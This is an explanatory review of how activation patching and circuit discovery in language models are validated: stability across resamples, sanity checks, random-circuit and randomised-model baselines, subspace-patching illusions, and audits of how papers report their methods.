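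The 0.56 probably overstates how much a circuit would change if another team wrote its own prompts. A bootstrap is meant to imitate fresh sampling, but circuits from newly generated datasets agreed with one another far better, with an average of 0.79. Accuracy also differed. On IOI, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but only 15% with new datasets. This suggests that the conditions differed in more than the resampling. Méloux and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise.

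The high overlap between paraphrased datasets seems to conflict with the finding that templates activate different circuits. Both could be true if each dataset mixes several templates, because two similar mixtures can have similar averages even when results differ between the templates within them.

The Jaccard index also has limits as a measure of quality. An algorithm that returned the same edges regardless of the data would score a perfect 1. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for subject-verb agreement were among the more stable ones in the table, but their outputs differed from the model's on 80% of prompts. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so authors need to report the number of edges alongside the index. The index also gives marginal and essential edges equal weight, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could have a stable core even if its other edges vary.

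A better estimator removes some of the instability. EAP-IG follows an activation $a$ as the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. It multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient $g$ of the metric. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which multiplies each gradient by the change in that step alone:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

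The two methods differ when an activation changes unevenly. If most of the change happens while the metric is insensitive to the activation, EAP-IG scores it too highly. Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four models and three tasks, using four samples of 1,000 prompts at a time and treating each template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with comparable faithfulness. They did not use the 100-resample bootstrap, so whether CEAP would meet the 0.8 threshold is unknown. No estimator can remove the variation that exact patching also finds, and circuits also depend on other search settings.

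### Different edges, same computation

A low Jaccard index need not mean that two circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words that ends by repeating its opening words, and must predict the word that followed them the first time. The team drew the words from four bands, grouped by frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. They generated three datasets for each condition and used Conmy and colleagues' algorithm to extract a circuit for each model on each dataset, giving 75 circuits.

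Circuits from the same band had a mean Jaccard index of 0.80 in the smallest model and only 0.39 in the largest. But their performance hardly differed. A circuit extracted from one dataset and tested on another from the same band kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

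The team also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

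Transfer tests of this kind have to keep only the edges in the circuit. If the experimenter keeps every outgoing edge of the circuit's components, even an incomplete circuit performs well. For the edges common to all conditions, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across models under the strict test, and from 0.51 to 0.99 under the looser one.

Two circuits can be equally accurate but fail on different prompts, so accuracy is a coarse measure of how similar they are. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts and err independently would agree on 82%, so these figures are weak evidence that the circuits make the same mistakes.

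The results on word frequency and on templates are compatible because changing the template alters the structure of the prompt, while changing how common the words are does not. The circuit found on the senator prompts failed on the teacher prompts. Running each circuit on the other's prompts distinguishes these cases, but measuring the overlap between the circuits does not. Low overlap mainly undermines claims about particular edges. A paper can still show that its circuit performs the task, but it needs to extract the circuit more than once to show that a given edge is a stable part of the circuit.

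Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times, and five times for models with a billion parameters or more, then keeping the edges that most extractions select. When the search uses exact patching, this takes far less compute than a full bootstrap. Their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, so at the same average, 100 resamples for a single model and task would take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours.

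### Intervals and sample sizes

A confidence interval for a fixed circuit's score takes almost no extra compute. The experimenter has already saved the two logit differences for each prompt, so they can resample the prompts thousands of times, keeping each pair together, and recalculate the ratio of means each time without running the model again. The middle 95% of the resulting ratios is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

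The per-prompt distribution is still needed alongside this interval. If the scores of 1,000 independent prompts have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, the 95% interval for their mean extends only about 3 points either side. The mean is then precise, but it is a poor predictor of the circuit's score on the next prompt.

The interval also depends on what the experimenter resamples. Drawing 1,000 prompts from 15 templates mostly varies the names and objects in the same 15 sentences. To estimate how the score would change with new wording, the experimenter has to resample whole templates, and 15 templates may give a wide interval. Results that share a circuit aren't independent either, so in a follow-up on subject-verb agreement, Bayat Makou and colleagues shuffled the condition labels within each set of circuits instead of counting every score as a separate observation.

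If researchers choose a circuit and score it on the same prompts, the confidence interval doesn't account for the luck involved in choosing it. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from 70% of their prompts, used 15% to set the cutoff and kept the last 15% for scoring.

A report on one circuit can fit all of this into a small table. The results here are invented:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
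| Test prompts | 1,000, separate from those used in the search; 15 templates, 500 prompts in each name order |
| Prompts the full model gets wrong | 9, all kept |
| Ratio of mean logit differences | 84% (95% interval 81 to 87%, resampling prompts) |
| Per-prompt ratios | Median 80%, quartiles 57% and 106% |
| Mean absolute gap | 1.1 logits; the full model's mean logit difference is 3.5 |
| By name order | BABA 92%, ABBA 76% |
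| By template | Lowest 61%, highest 103% |
| Stability of the circuit | Mean Jaccard index 0.71 over 100 bootstrap resamples; 214 edges on average |

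## Which sanity checks should accompany a patching result?

A patching effect can be stable across prompts and still come from a coding error, a corruption that removed nothing, or a search that would have found a circuit in any network. The two guides recommend some of the checks that would rule these out. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupted prompts that are as natural as the clean ones. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirming a circuit by noising everything outside it on a wide range of prompts. Checks that use random circuits or randomised models, and tests for patched directions, come from other papers.

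### Before the first patch

Patching can only locate a behaviour that the model has, so the experimenter runs the clean prompts without a patch and reports the accuracy and the mean logit difference. GPT-2 small passes this check easily on IOI, but GPT-2 XL averaged only 49.0% accuracy on the factual prompts that Zhang and Nanda used, so their results for that task include about as many failures as successes. The model may still prefer "Paris" to "Rome" on many of the failures, so the results aren't worthless, but repeating the sweep on the correct prompts alone would show whether the failures affect the results.

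The corrupted run needs the same check. If the corruption swaps the two names, the IOI logit difference should change sign. If it replaces them with three unrelated names, the logit difference should fall to about zero. If the logit difference stays near its clean value, the corruption has failed, and this would not be visible from the scaled patching effect alone.

A third check is to patch a run with its own activations. The output should not change, apart from rounding error. If it changes by more than that, the code may be shifting token positions when it pads the prompts, or saving a value before a normalisation step and inserting it after.

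Code that silently patches nothing also passes this test, so researchers should run a second test that copies the clean residual stream into the corrupted run at every token position after one layer. All later computation depends only on those vectors, so the patching effect must be exactly 1.

### Controls inside the same model

An effect of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of an irrelevant patch. For some control patches, the correct result is known in advance. If the IOI prompts differ only in the second "John", every activation before that token is identical in both runs, so patching there must have no effect. A nonzero effect means that the prompts or positions are misaligned. Patching at a later but unrelated token, such as "bottle", is a more informative control because the activations there can differ between the runs.

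The control for a claim about a group of heads is to patch random groups of the same number of heads from the same layers. The claim fails if the chosen group's effect falls within the range of the random groups' effects.

Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across the sweep. This avoids judging a heat map by eye, but it isn't a significance test. If the effects of all 144 heads were normally distributed noise, about seven would pass the threshold, which is the number they detected when they corrupted prompts by replacing tokens and measured logit difference.

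Those seven heads are very unlikely to be noise, because they all belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads. Seven heads drawn at random would all be in that circuit about three times in a million. A new task has no published circuit to compare with, so the experimenter has to repeat the sweep on fresh prompts and see whether the same heads pass.

### Testing a circuit against random circuits

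In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the informal criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests. In each test, the experimenter rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be unlikely under it. The paper uses a 5% significance level.

In their three strict tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so rejecting it counts against the circuit.

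| Test | Null hypothesis | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt (within 10 percentage points of 50%) | Count how often each one wins |
| Independence | After the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores | Measure the dependence and compare it with the dependence after shuffling |
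| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, over 90% of the time | Add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and repeat to get a reference distribution |

The minimality test runs once per edge, so it includes a correction for multiple comparisons. A circuit fails if the test rejects the null hypothesis for even one edge.

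Shi and colleagues tried the tests on six published circuits. Two were synthetic, in transformers compiled from short programs, so the true circuit was known. These matched the ideal, as they should. Researchers had found the other four by studying trained models:

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
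| Python documentation | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence failures are less serious than they sound. The test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that trails the model by 0.01 on every prompt fails. A circuit that is off by 3 on every prompt can still pass if the errors alternate in direction. A pass is also weak evidence, because it means only that the data did not contradict the ideal, which is more likely with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often a bad circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests.

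The minimality failures have clearer practical consequences. When the team removed edges, starting with the least important, the greater-than circuit stayed faithful after losing about half of them, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. Neither guide requires minimality, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that circuit researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit. But readers who treat each edge as part of the mechanism need to know that many can be removed.

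Two more flexible tests compare the candidate with 100 random circuits, which the team built by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a chosen size. In these tests the null hypothesis is unfavourable to the candidate, so rejecting it supports the candidate.

The null hypothesis of the *sufficiency* test is that the candidate circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of the random circuits. All four circuits beat random circuits much larger than themselves. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits 90% of the model's size, and the other two beat random circuits 30% of its size. Random circuits of the candidate's own size are a much easier comparison because most will lack some essential connection, so it is more informative to increase their size until the candidate is no longer more faithful.

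The null hypothesis for *partial necessity* is that removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from outside the candidate, but not all passed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. For IOI and greater-than, replacing the activations on every edge did less damage than replacing those in the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, particularly when the replacement activations come from a counterfactual prompt.

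### Running the method on a randomised model

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability methods can similarly return plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which contain no mechanism for the task.

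Their remedy is to run the analysis on such networks deliberately:

1. Choose a score, such as the circuit's faithfulness, and calculate it for the trained model.
2. Randomise the weights, keep the architecture, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for a circuit.
3. Do this for $B$ randomised models and count how many score at least as high as the trained one.
4. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised models that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

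Twenty randomised models are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold. If none of them matches the trained model, $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048.

The paper's experiments use *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read information from activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. Much of the information was already in the token embeddings, and random layers pass some of it on.

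This is indirect evidence about patching, since a probe only needs the information to be present, while a patch has to change the output. For causal methods, Méloux and colleagues rely on earlier work, including exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations even when the weights were random. These experiments don't show how often an ordinary patching sweep produces a false positive in a randomised language model.

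The scaled effect is especially unreliable in this test because a randomised model barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one. The pre-patching checks would exclude such a model, and the unscaled effects make the problem obvious.

A fully randomised model is also a weak comparison. Resetting one block of layers tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained checkpoint tests whether the result appears before training is complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that authors report which comparison they chose, but exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Lan and colleagues' examples of what an auditor should look for include random models, scrambled labels and shuffled weights.

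An explanation that beats a randomised model may still be one of several that fit equally well. Suppose two components A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. If components outside the circuit are set to zero, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model's output perfectly, and choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. To break the tie, the experimenter can set A to 1 while the input is 0. The model now outputs 1, but the circuit {B} still predicts 0. Testing whether a proposed circuit predicts the results of further patches is therefore a stricter check than testing whether it reproduces the unpatched output.

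### Patching a direction inside a component

So far, each patch has replaced a component's whole activation. An experimenter who thinks that a feature occupies only part of it can instead patch along a *direction*, a vector $v$ of length 1. The patch changes how far the activation extends along $v$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that replacing an activation's component in a subspace with the component from another run can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

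Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is always $x$. The first two units can be thought of as an MLP and the third as the residual stream bypassing it. The table shows patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units | Output |
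|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first two units, completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction between the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first unit varies with the input but isn't used by any later computation, while the second is always zero, though changing it would change the output. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, so patching along the diagonal direction, which weights the two units equally, adds 2 to each. The second unit is now 2, and the output becomes 5. An experimenter who saw only this result would conclude that the first two units carry the signal, even though patching both units completely doesn't change the output.

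Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for the signal that encodes which name came first in an IOI sentence. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and the residual stream after that layer. The figures are the average share of the logit difference that the patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

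| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later weights can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the unreadable part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. The residual stream direction passes both checks. For that direction, "readable" means readable by the name movers, since at least one later component can read any given part of the residual stream.

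The team tested the directions on names, objects, places and templates that the search had not used, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests the direction reflects the geometry of the activations more than anything the MLP learned.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and see these results as facts about distributed representations. Activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the output of later weights, so a good direction may well have a component along them.

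They support this with the toy network, where the readable-part test would wrongly reject the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Applying the test to that unit moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

However, the calculation depends on scaling. It leaves the readable part shorter than length 1, but the patching formula requires length 1. Rescaled to that length, the readable part moves the output all the way to 5. The rescaled readable part of the suspicious diagonal direction does the same, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two directions. It works only if the first two units count as a separate component, because the readable part of the diagonal is then the second unit, and patching that unit does nothing. Makelov and colleagues accept that their argument needs such boundaries, and they defend them in real models by arguing that attention heads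 and MLPs do different kinds of work.

The reply also questions the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the log-odds between two answers while moving a probability only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half is large for one component, because three such components together would change the answer.

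The disagreement is partly about whether a pathway that only an intervention activates belongs in an explanation of the model. Someone who wants to steer the model may not care whether the pathway is normally active. The −8% is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP to track name order on ordinary prompts, whatever the direction is called. It isn't conclusive, since two real signals inside the MLP could cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely to be common.

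Patching whole heads or layers doesn't split an activation in this way. Anyone who patches a learned direction should also patch the whole component and report both results, along with how often the answer changes. If only the direction patch works, the claim that the component carries the feature needs other evidence. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where no information can bypass the patch at that token.

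### Prompts that the search has not seen

Both sides of that dispute want patching results tested on held-out prompts. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when its training prompts contain only a few names. In a separate factual-recall experiment, they learned a direction from one pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that such a direction may only mean "return the other answer", and ask for many training examples and a separate test set.

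Circuits should also be tested on held-out names and templates, for the same reason. If the score drops sharply on these prompts, the circuit depends on details of the original ones. A good score extends the claim only to prompts like the new ones. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching does not support claims about behaviour outside the tested distribution.

### Components whose effects cancel

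A search for a small circuit can leave out components whose effects cancel if the test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. For example, if A contributes 3 to the logit difference, B contributes 2 and C contributes −2, the search could propose A alone as the circuit.

| Components ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| B and C | 3 |
| B only | 1 |
| C only | 5 |

The circuit scores 100%, although B and C each have a large effect. A search that rewards small size will select A alone over all three. In a real model, the search covers thousands of edges and may find many combinations whose errors offset one another. Zero and mean ablation make this easier because they insert the same value on every prompt, so the same set of errors can offset one another across prompts.

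Wang and colleagues' additional criteria don't fully solve the problem. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván describe a model in which one node does the task and two others always output +1 and −1. The working node alone and the circuit of all three nodes both count as faithful, complete and minimal under those criteria. Removing only one constant node from the larger circuit ruins the output, so both constant nodes look essential. Niels and Iván conclude that a minimality test has to remove groups of nodes as well as single ones.

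Leaving out the cancelling pair is harmless in their example because the two nodes carry no information about the prompt, but B and C in the table above might carry a great deal. To test whether a circuit depends on cancellation, the experimenter can ablate random subsets of the outside components. If the circuit accounts for the behaviour, the logit difference should stay near 3 for every subset. Here it ranges from 1 to 5 but averages exactly 3 over the four rows, so the experimenter has to report the spread.

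Experimenters can also check the circuit search itself by running it on a task that the model doesn't perform, such as mapping each name to an arbitrary answer word. If the search still returns a small circuit with a high score, a high score on the real task is weak evidence that the model uses the circuit found there.

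## Have later circuit papers followed the advice?

Judging whether the guides changed anything requires knowing what researchers did before them. Miller and colleagues document this for seven well-known studies published from 2020 to 2023, the year Zhang and Nanda posted their comparison.

### Seven early studies, two kinds of test

The table shows how Miller and colleagues coded each study and identifies the studies by subject. "Restores" means the experimenters put clean activations into a corrupted run, and "damages" means they removed information from a clean run. The complement is everything outside the circuit.

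| Study | Units | Patched | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias (2020) | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean activation | All | Restores | Circuit |
| Factual recall (2022) | Layers | Nodes | Clean activation | Specific | Restores | Circuit |
| IOI (2022) | Heads | Nodes in tests, paths in the search | Mean | Specific | Damages | Complement |
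| Automated circuit discovery (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted activation | All | Damages | Complement |
| Python documentation (2023) | Heads | Nodes | Clean activation | All in tests, specific in the search | Restores | Circuit |
| Greater-than (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted activation | All | Damages | Complement |
| Athletes and their sports (2023) | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted activation | Specific | Damages | Complement |

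No two rows match, but some are similar. The greater-than and sports studies differ only in token positions, and the greater-than study differs from automated circuit discovery only because it patches paths instead of edges.

The last two columns show that three of the seven studies restored the circuit and four damaged its complement. A circuit can pass either test while omitting a redundant component, and none of the studies used either of the two tests that can detect the omission.

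The table has no column for the metric or the corruption method, the two choices Zhang and Nanda studied most closely. For example, the factual recall row lists "clean activation", which is accurate but does not show that Meng and colleagues inserted it into a run corrupted with noise. The table therefore provides a baseline for the direction of patching, but it cannot show whether researchers later moved from noise to replacement or from probability to logit difference.

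### An audit of a different kind of disclosure

Lin and Liu audited more recent papers in 2026, but they looked for *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which a measured effect supports the proposed mechanism and not some other one. One such assumption for patching is that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway. A *validation metric*, such as faithfulness, measures what happened when the experimenters intervened. Lin and Liu object that papers report validation metrics as support for causal claims without stating the assumptions that would justify the inference.

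Their first sample was ten papers that they chose by hand and one person coded:

- None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed assumptions in part, and four stated none explicitly.
- Five treated a validation metric as causal support, and three did so with caveats. The two that kept the issues separate were both studies of how interpretability methods fail.
- None tested whether an assumption was false. Three reported some analysis of how sensitive their results were.

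The last count may be too harsh. Lin and Liu recorded no falsifiability evidence for the IOI paper, but Wang and colleagues' completeness test in that paper bears directly on the first assumption Lin and Liu list for patching, that the circuit accounts for all causal pathways. The IOI circuit failed the hardest version of that test.

Two people then coded a second sample of 30 papers. Again, no paper received credit for a dedicated section. Lin and Liu counted 19 papers that treated a validation metric as causal support when they settled disagreements in the papers' favour, and 26 when they settled them the other way. The coders' agreement was moderate at best. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 for validation metrics and 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions. When another person recoded the 30 papers, kappa with the earlier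 labels was only 0.25 and 0.08, respectively.

The coders of the second sample saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, but not its main text. A paper can have a section on assumptions that its abstract doesn't mention, so the 0 out of 30 means only that no abstract indicated one. The 0 out of 10 is better evidence that such sections are missing, because that coder searched the main texts, but the sample was small and chosen to illustrate a position. Lin and Liu say that neither sample estimates how common the problem is.

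Patching papers did better than the others. Under the lenient rule, two of the seven treated a validation metric as causal support. So did all six papers on sparse autoencoders (small networks that re-express activations as more interpretable features) and all three on causal abstraction (which matches a model's internal states to the variables of a simpler algorithm). Lin and Liu attribute the difference to the literature on patching illusions, which may have made authors more careful. With only seven patching papers, it could also be chance.

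None of this measures whether papers followed the patching recommendations. A paper could corrupt its prompts with noise, report only probabilities, patch in one direction and still do well in the audit by stating its assumptions, while one that followed every recommendation in the guides could do badly. Half of the first sample also dates from 2023 or earlier, too early for the guides to have had much influence.

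### Eight recent papers

No one appears to have published a full-text census of patching practice. Lan and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to record and compare such practices across studies. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, describes the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that are "often left implicit", but gives no count.

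The closest thing to a survey is *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which covers a related technique. It examined the methods sections of five papers that evaluate sparse autoencoders by ablation. Its ethics statement notes that an audit of methods sections cannot detect controls that researchers ran but did not report.

That limit also applies to the eight papers below, a small sample from 2025 and 2026. Five of them, or their authors, have already come up. The other three are *Failure by Interference* (2025), on why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses; *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how they count letters; and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), on how they arrive at the confidence they express in an answer.

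These papers are a convenience sample, found by searching for work that describes its patching method. They probably explain their choices better than most, and the proportions can't be generalized to the field. Each row covers one experiment or a closely related set of experiments. The last column gives one check from the paper, which may contain others.

| Paper | Corrupted input or replacement value | Direction | Metric | One check |
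|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Failure by Interference* | Counterfactual prompts | Noising outside the circuit | Logit of the correct token, relative to the highest logit | Tried faster approximations, which gave unfaithful circuits |
| *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* | Counterfactual prompts | Denoising | Scaled restoration score | Three ways of changing the same question |
| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | Corrupted answer tokens | Denoising | Stated confidence, logit difference, change of first token | Patched a neighbouring position, with almost no recovery |
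| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Counterfactual prompts in the search, zeros in the tests | Noising, then ablation of the circuit | Accuracy | Random components of the same number and type |
| Gao and Gao | Activations from another prompt | Noising outside the circuit | Difference in log probability | Random heads |
| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaussian noise | Denoising | Share of the trigger's effect recovered | Repeated with neutral words on 30 prompts |
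| Nadaf | Rejected answer to the same question | Noising | Change in reward | Compared patching with direct contributions |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Edges outside the circuit removed | Circuit tested alone | Accuracy | Prompts kept out of the search |

Most of these papers build corrupted inputs from ordinary text, as the guides recommend. The letter-counting study does this especially well. It starts from "The number of a's in apple is", where the answer is 1. Changing either the word to "ada" or the letter to "p" makes the answer 2, and changing both makes it 0. Researchers can therefore trace information about the word by changing only the word, and information about the letter by changing only the letter, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for exploratory work.

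*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites Zhang and Nanda's paper but departs from their advice. It uses counterfactual prompts to find circuits but sets activations to zero to test them. Its only stated reason is that zero ablation is one of several methods in the literature. However, it also repeats the experiments with mean ablation and reaches the same conclusions, which answers the main objection to zero ablation better than an argument for the method would have.

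The same paper shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of control. It extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and tested them on 200 held-out prompts per task. For most tasks, removing the circuit's heads and MLPs reduced accuracy more than removing random components of the same number and type, with 95% confidence intervals. But removing a circuit found for a different task did nearly as much damage, so beating the random control does not show that a circuit is specific to its task. With circuits from EAP-IG, the gradient-based approximation to patching, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. The circuits shared many MLP layers, which seem necessary for almost everything the models do. Neither guide recommends this second control.

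The metrics vary more. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* cites both guides and uses three metrics, which agreed. Restoring either of two positions recovered much of the effect on all three, while restoring the position next to one of them recovered almost nothing. *Failure by Interference* uses one metric, the logit of the correct token divided by the highest logit, and credits an earlier study for its approach.

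That metric has two weaknesses. First, when the correct token ranks first, the metric is 1 regardless of its lead. If the correct token has a logit of 15, the metric is 1 whether the runner-up has 14 or 5, although the logit difference is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Second, the metric can change when the model's output doesn't. If the correct token is second, with 14 against 15, the metric is 0.93, but adding 100 to every logit would raise it to 0.99 without changing the output. These weaknesses don't show that the paper's circuits are wrong, but reporting the logit difference as well would have shown how much they affected the results.

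The reason authors give most clearly for departing from exact patching is the compute it requires. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites Heimersheim and Nanda's guide but uses EAP-IG, because patching $k$ components on $n$ prompts takes on the order of $nk$ runs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, that is about 144,000 runs. *Failure by Interference* used exact patching because the approximations it tried in preliminary tests did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. To reduce the compute, it searched only the attention heads and kept every MLP layer in the circuit. Its faithfulness scores therefore measure whether the chosen heads work with all the MLPs intact, which is an easier test than removing everything outside a small circuit.

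Fewer papers seem to patch in both directions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* approximates noising in its search and removes components in its tests, so neither stage restores a behaviour. Nadaf wrote software that can patch in both directions, but ran only noising. Chen et al. and Vaidyanathan et al. compared the two directions systematically, but they were partly studying how the directions differ.

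Papers also report variation unevenly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts a circuit for every prompt and measures how much of each one recurs. When circuits contained the top 10% of components, 88.6% of the components in the median circuit appeared in at least half of all the circuits. For individual MLP neurons, the median was 3.9%. These figures measure how often components recur, so they complement a distribution of faithfulness scores across prompts but can't replace it.

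In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues are less favourable about interpretability as a whole. They write that many proposed methods lack adequate comparisons with simple baselines such as random activations, and that papers may not report negative results or failures. The controls in the table may therefore not be typical.

### What shared tools fix

Researchers may follow a recommendation without reading a guide if their software applies it automatically. The *MIB* benchmark goes furthest, making several choices for everyone who submits a method. It supplies the counterfactual prompts, divides the data into fixed splits and scores circuits by logit difference, with a random circuit for comparison. Differences between scores on its leaderboard therefore can't come from one team using noise and another using swapped names. The benchmark's baseline results cover four models, from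 GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

This makes search methods comparable, but it doesn't set standards for claims about new behaviours. A researcher studying how a model refuses requests has to write the prompts and choose the corruption without help from the benchmark. *MIB*'s two main scores, CPR and CMD, also don't measure how much results differ between prompts. Both are calculated from the circuit's performance with the rest of the model ablated, so they miss redundant components, as the seven early studies did.

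CircuitKIT is a software library meant for researchers with their own data. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has 13 search algorithms, with EAP-IG as the recommended default, and its default metric is logit difference. Before a search, the library can grade a dataset green, yellow or red. It checks, among other things, whether the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens, whether the model usually answers correctly and whether the logit differences carry enough signal. It also marks a scaled score as invalid if the clean and corrupted runs are too close together, which prevents the very large percentages that small denominators produce.

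One command then runs six checks on the circuit:

| Check | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Noise everything outside the circuit |
| Ablation | Replace everything outside the circuit with zeros or means |
| Stability | Repeat the search on resampled data |
| Robustness | Rescore the circuit on paraphrases, added distractions and other counterfactuals |
| Baselines | Compare with random circuits, and with circuits chosen by the size of their weights |
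| Generalisation | Score the circuit on a related task |

Running the first two checks together is useful because they can disagree sharply. Seth and colleagues searched for circuits in six models on two tasks, IOI and greater-than. Across the 12 combinations, the causal patching scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, but the ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. In another experiment, they extracted a circuit for refusing harmful requests. It recovered 85% of the behaviour under patching, which would have looked like a success if reported alone, but it scored −2.61 when they set everything outside it to zero. The isolated circuit favoured complying with harmful requests even more strongly than the full model favoured complying with harmless ones.

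On IOI in the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the circuit had a perfect patching score, but its result was only 1.2 times that of a random circuit of the same size. This may be partly because these circuits are large. At the setting Seth and colleagues used, the circuit for Llama-3.2-1B kept 371 of the model's 528 heads and MLPs (70%), and a test that leaves that much of a model intact is easy to pass.

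Size also affects the stability scores. Across the 12 combinations, circuits from different samples had a mean Jaccard index of 0.80 to 0.92, which would meet the threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues proposed. But two random selections of 371 components out of 528 would have an index of about 0.54. Méloux and colleagues found a much lower index of 0.39 for IOI in the same Llama model, but their circuits were made of individual edges, which overlap less by chance. Seth and colleagues also used only three resamples.

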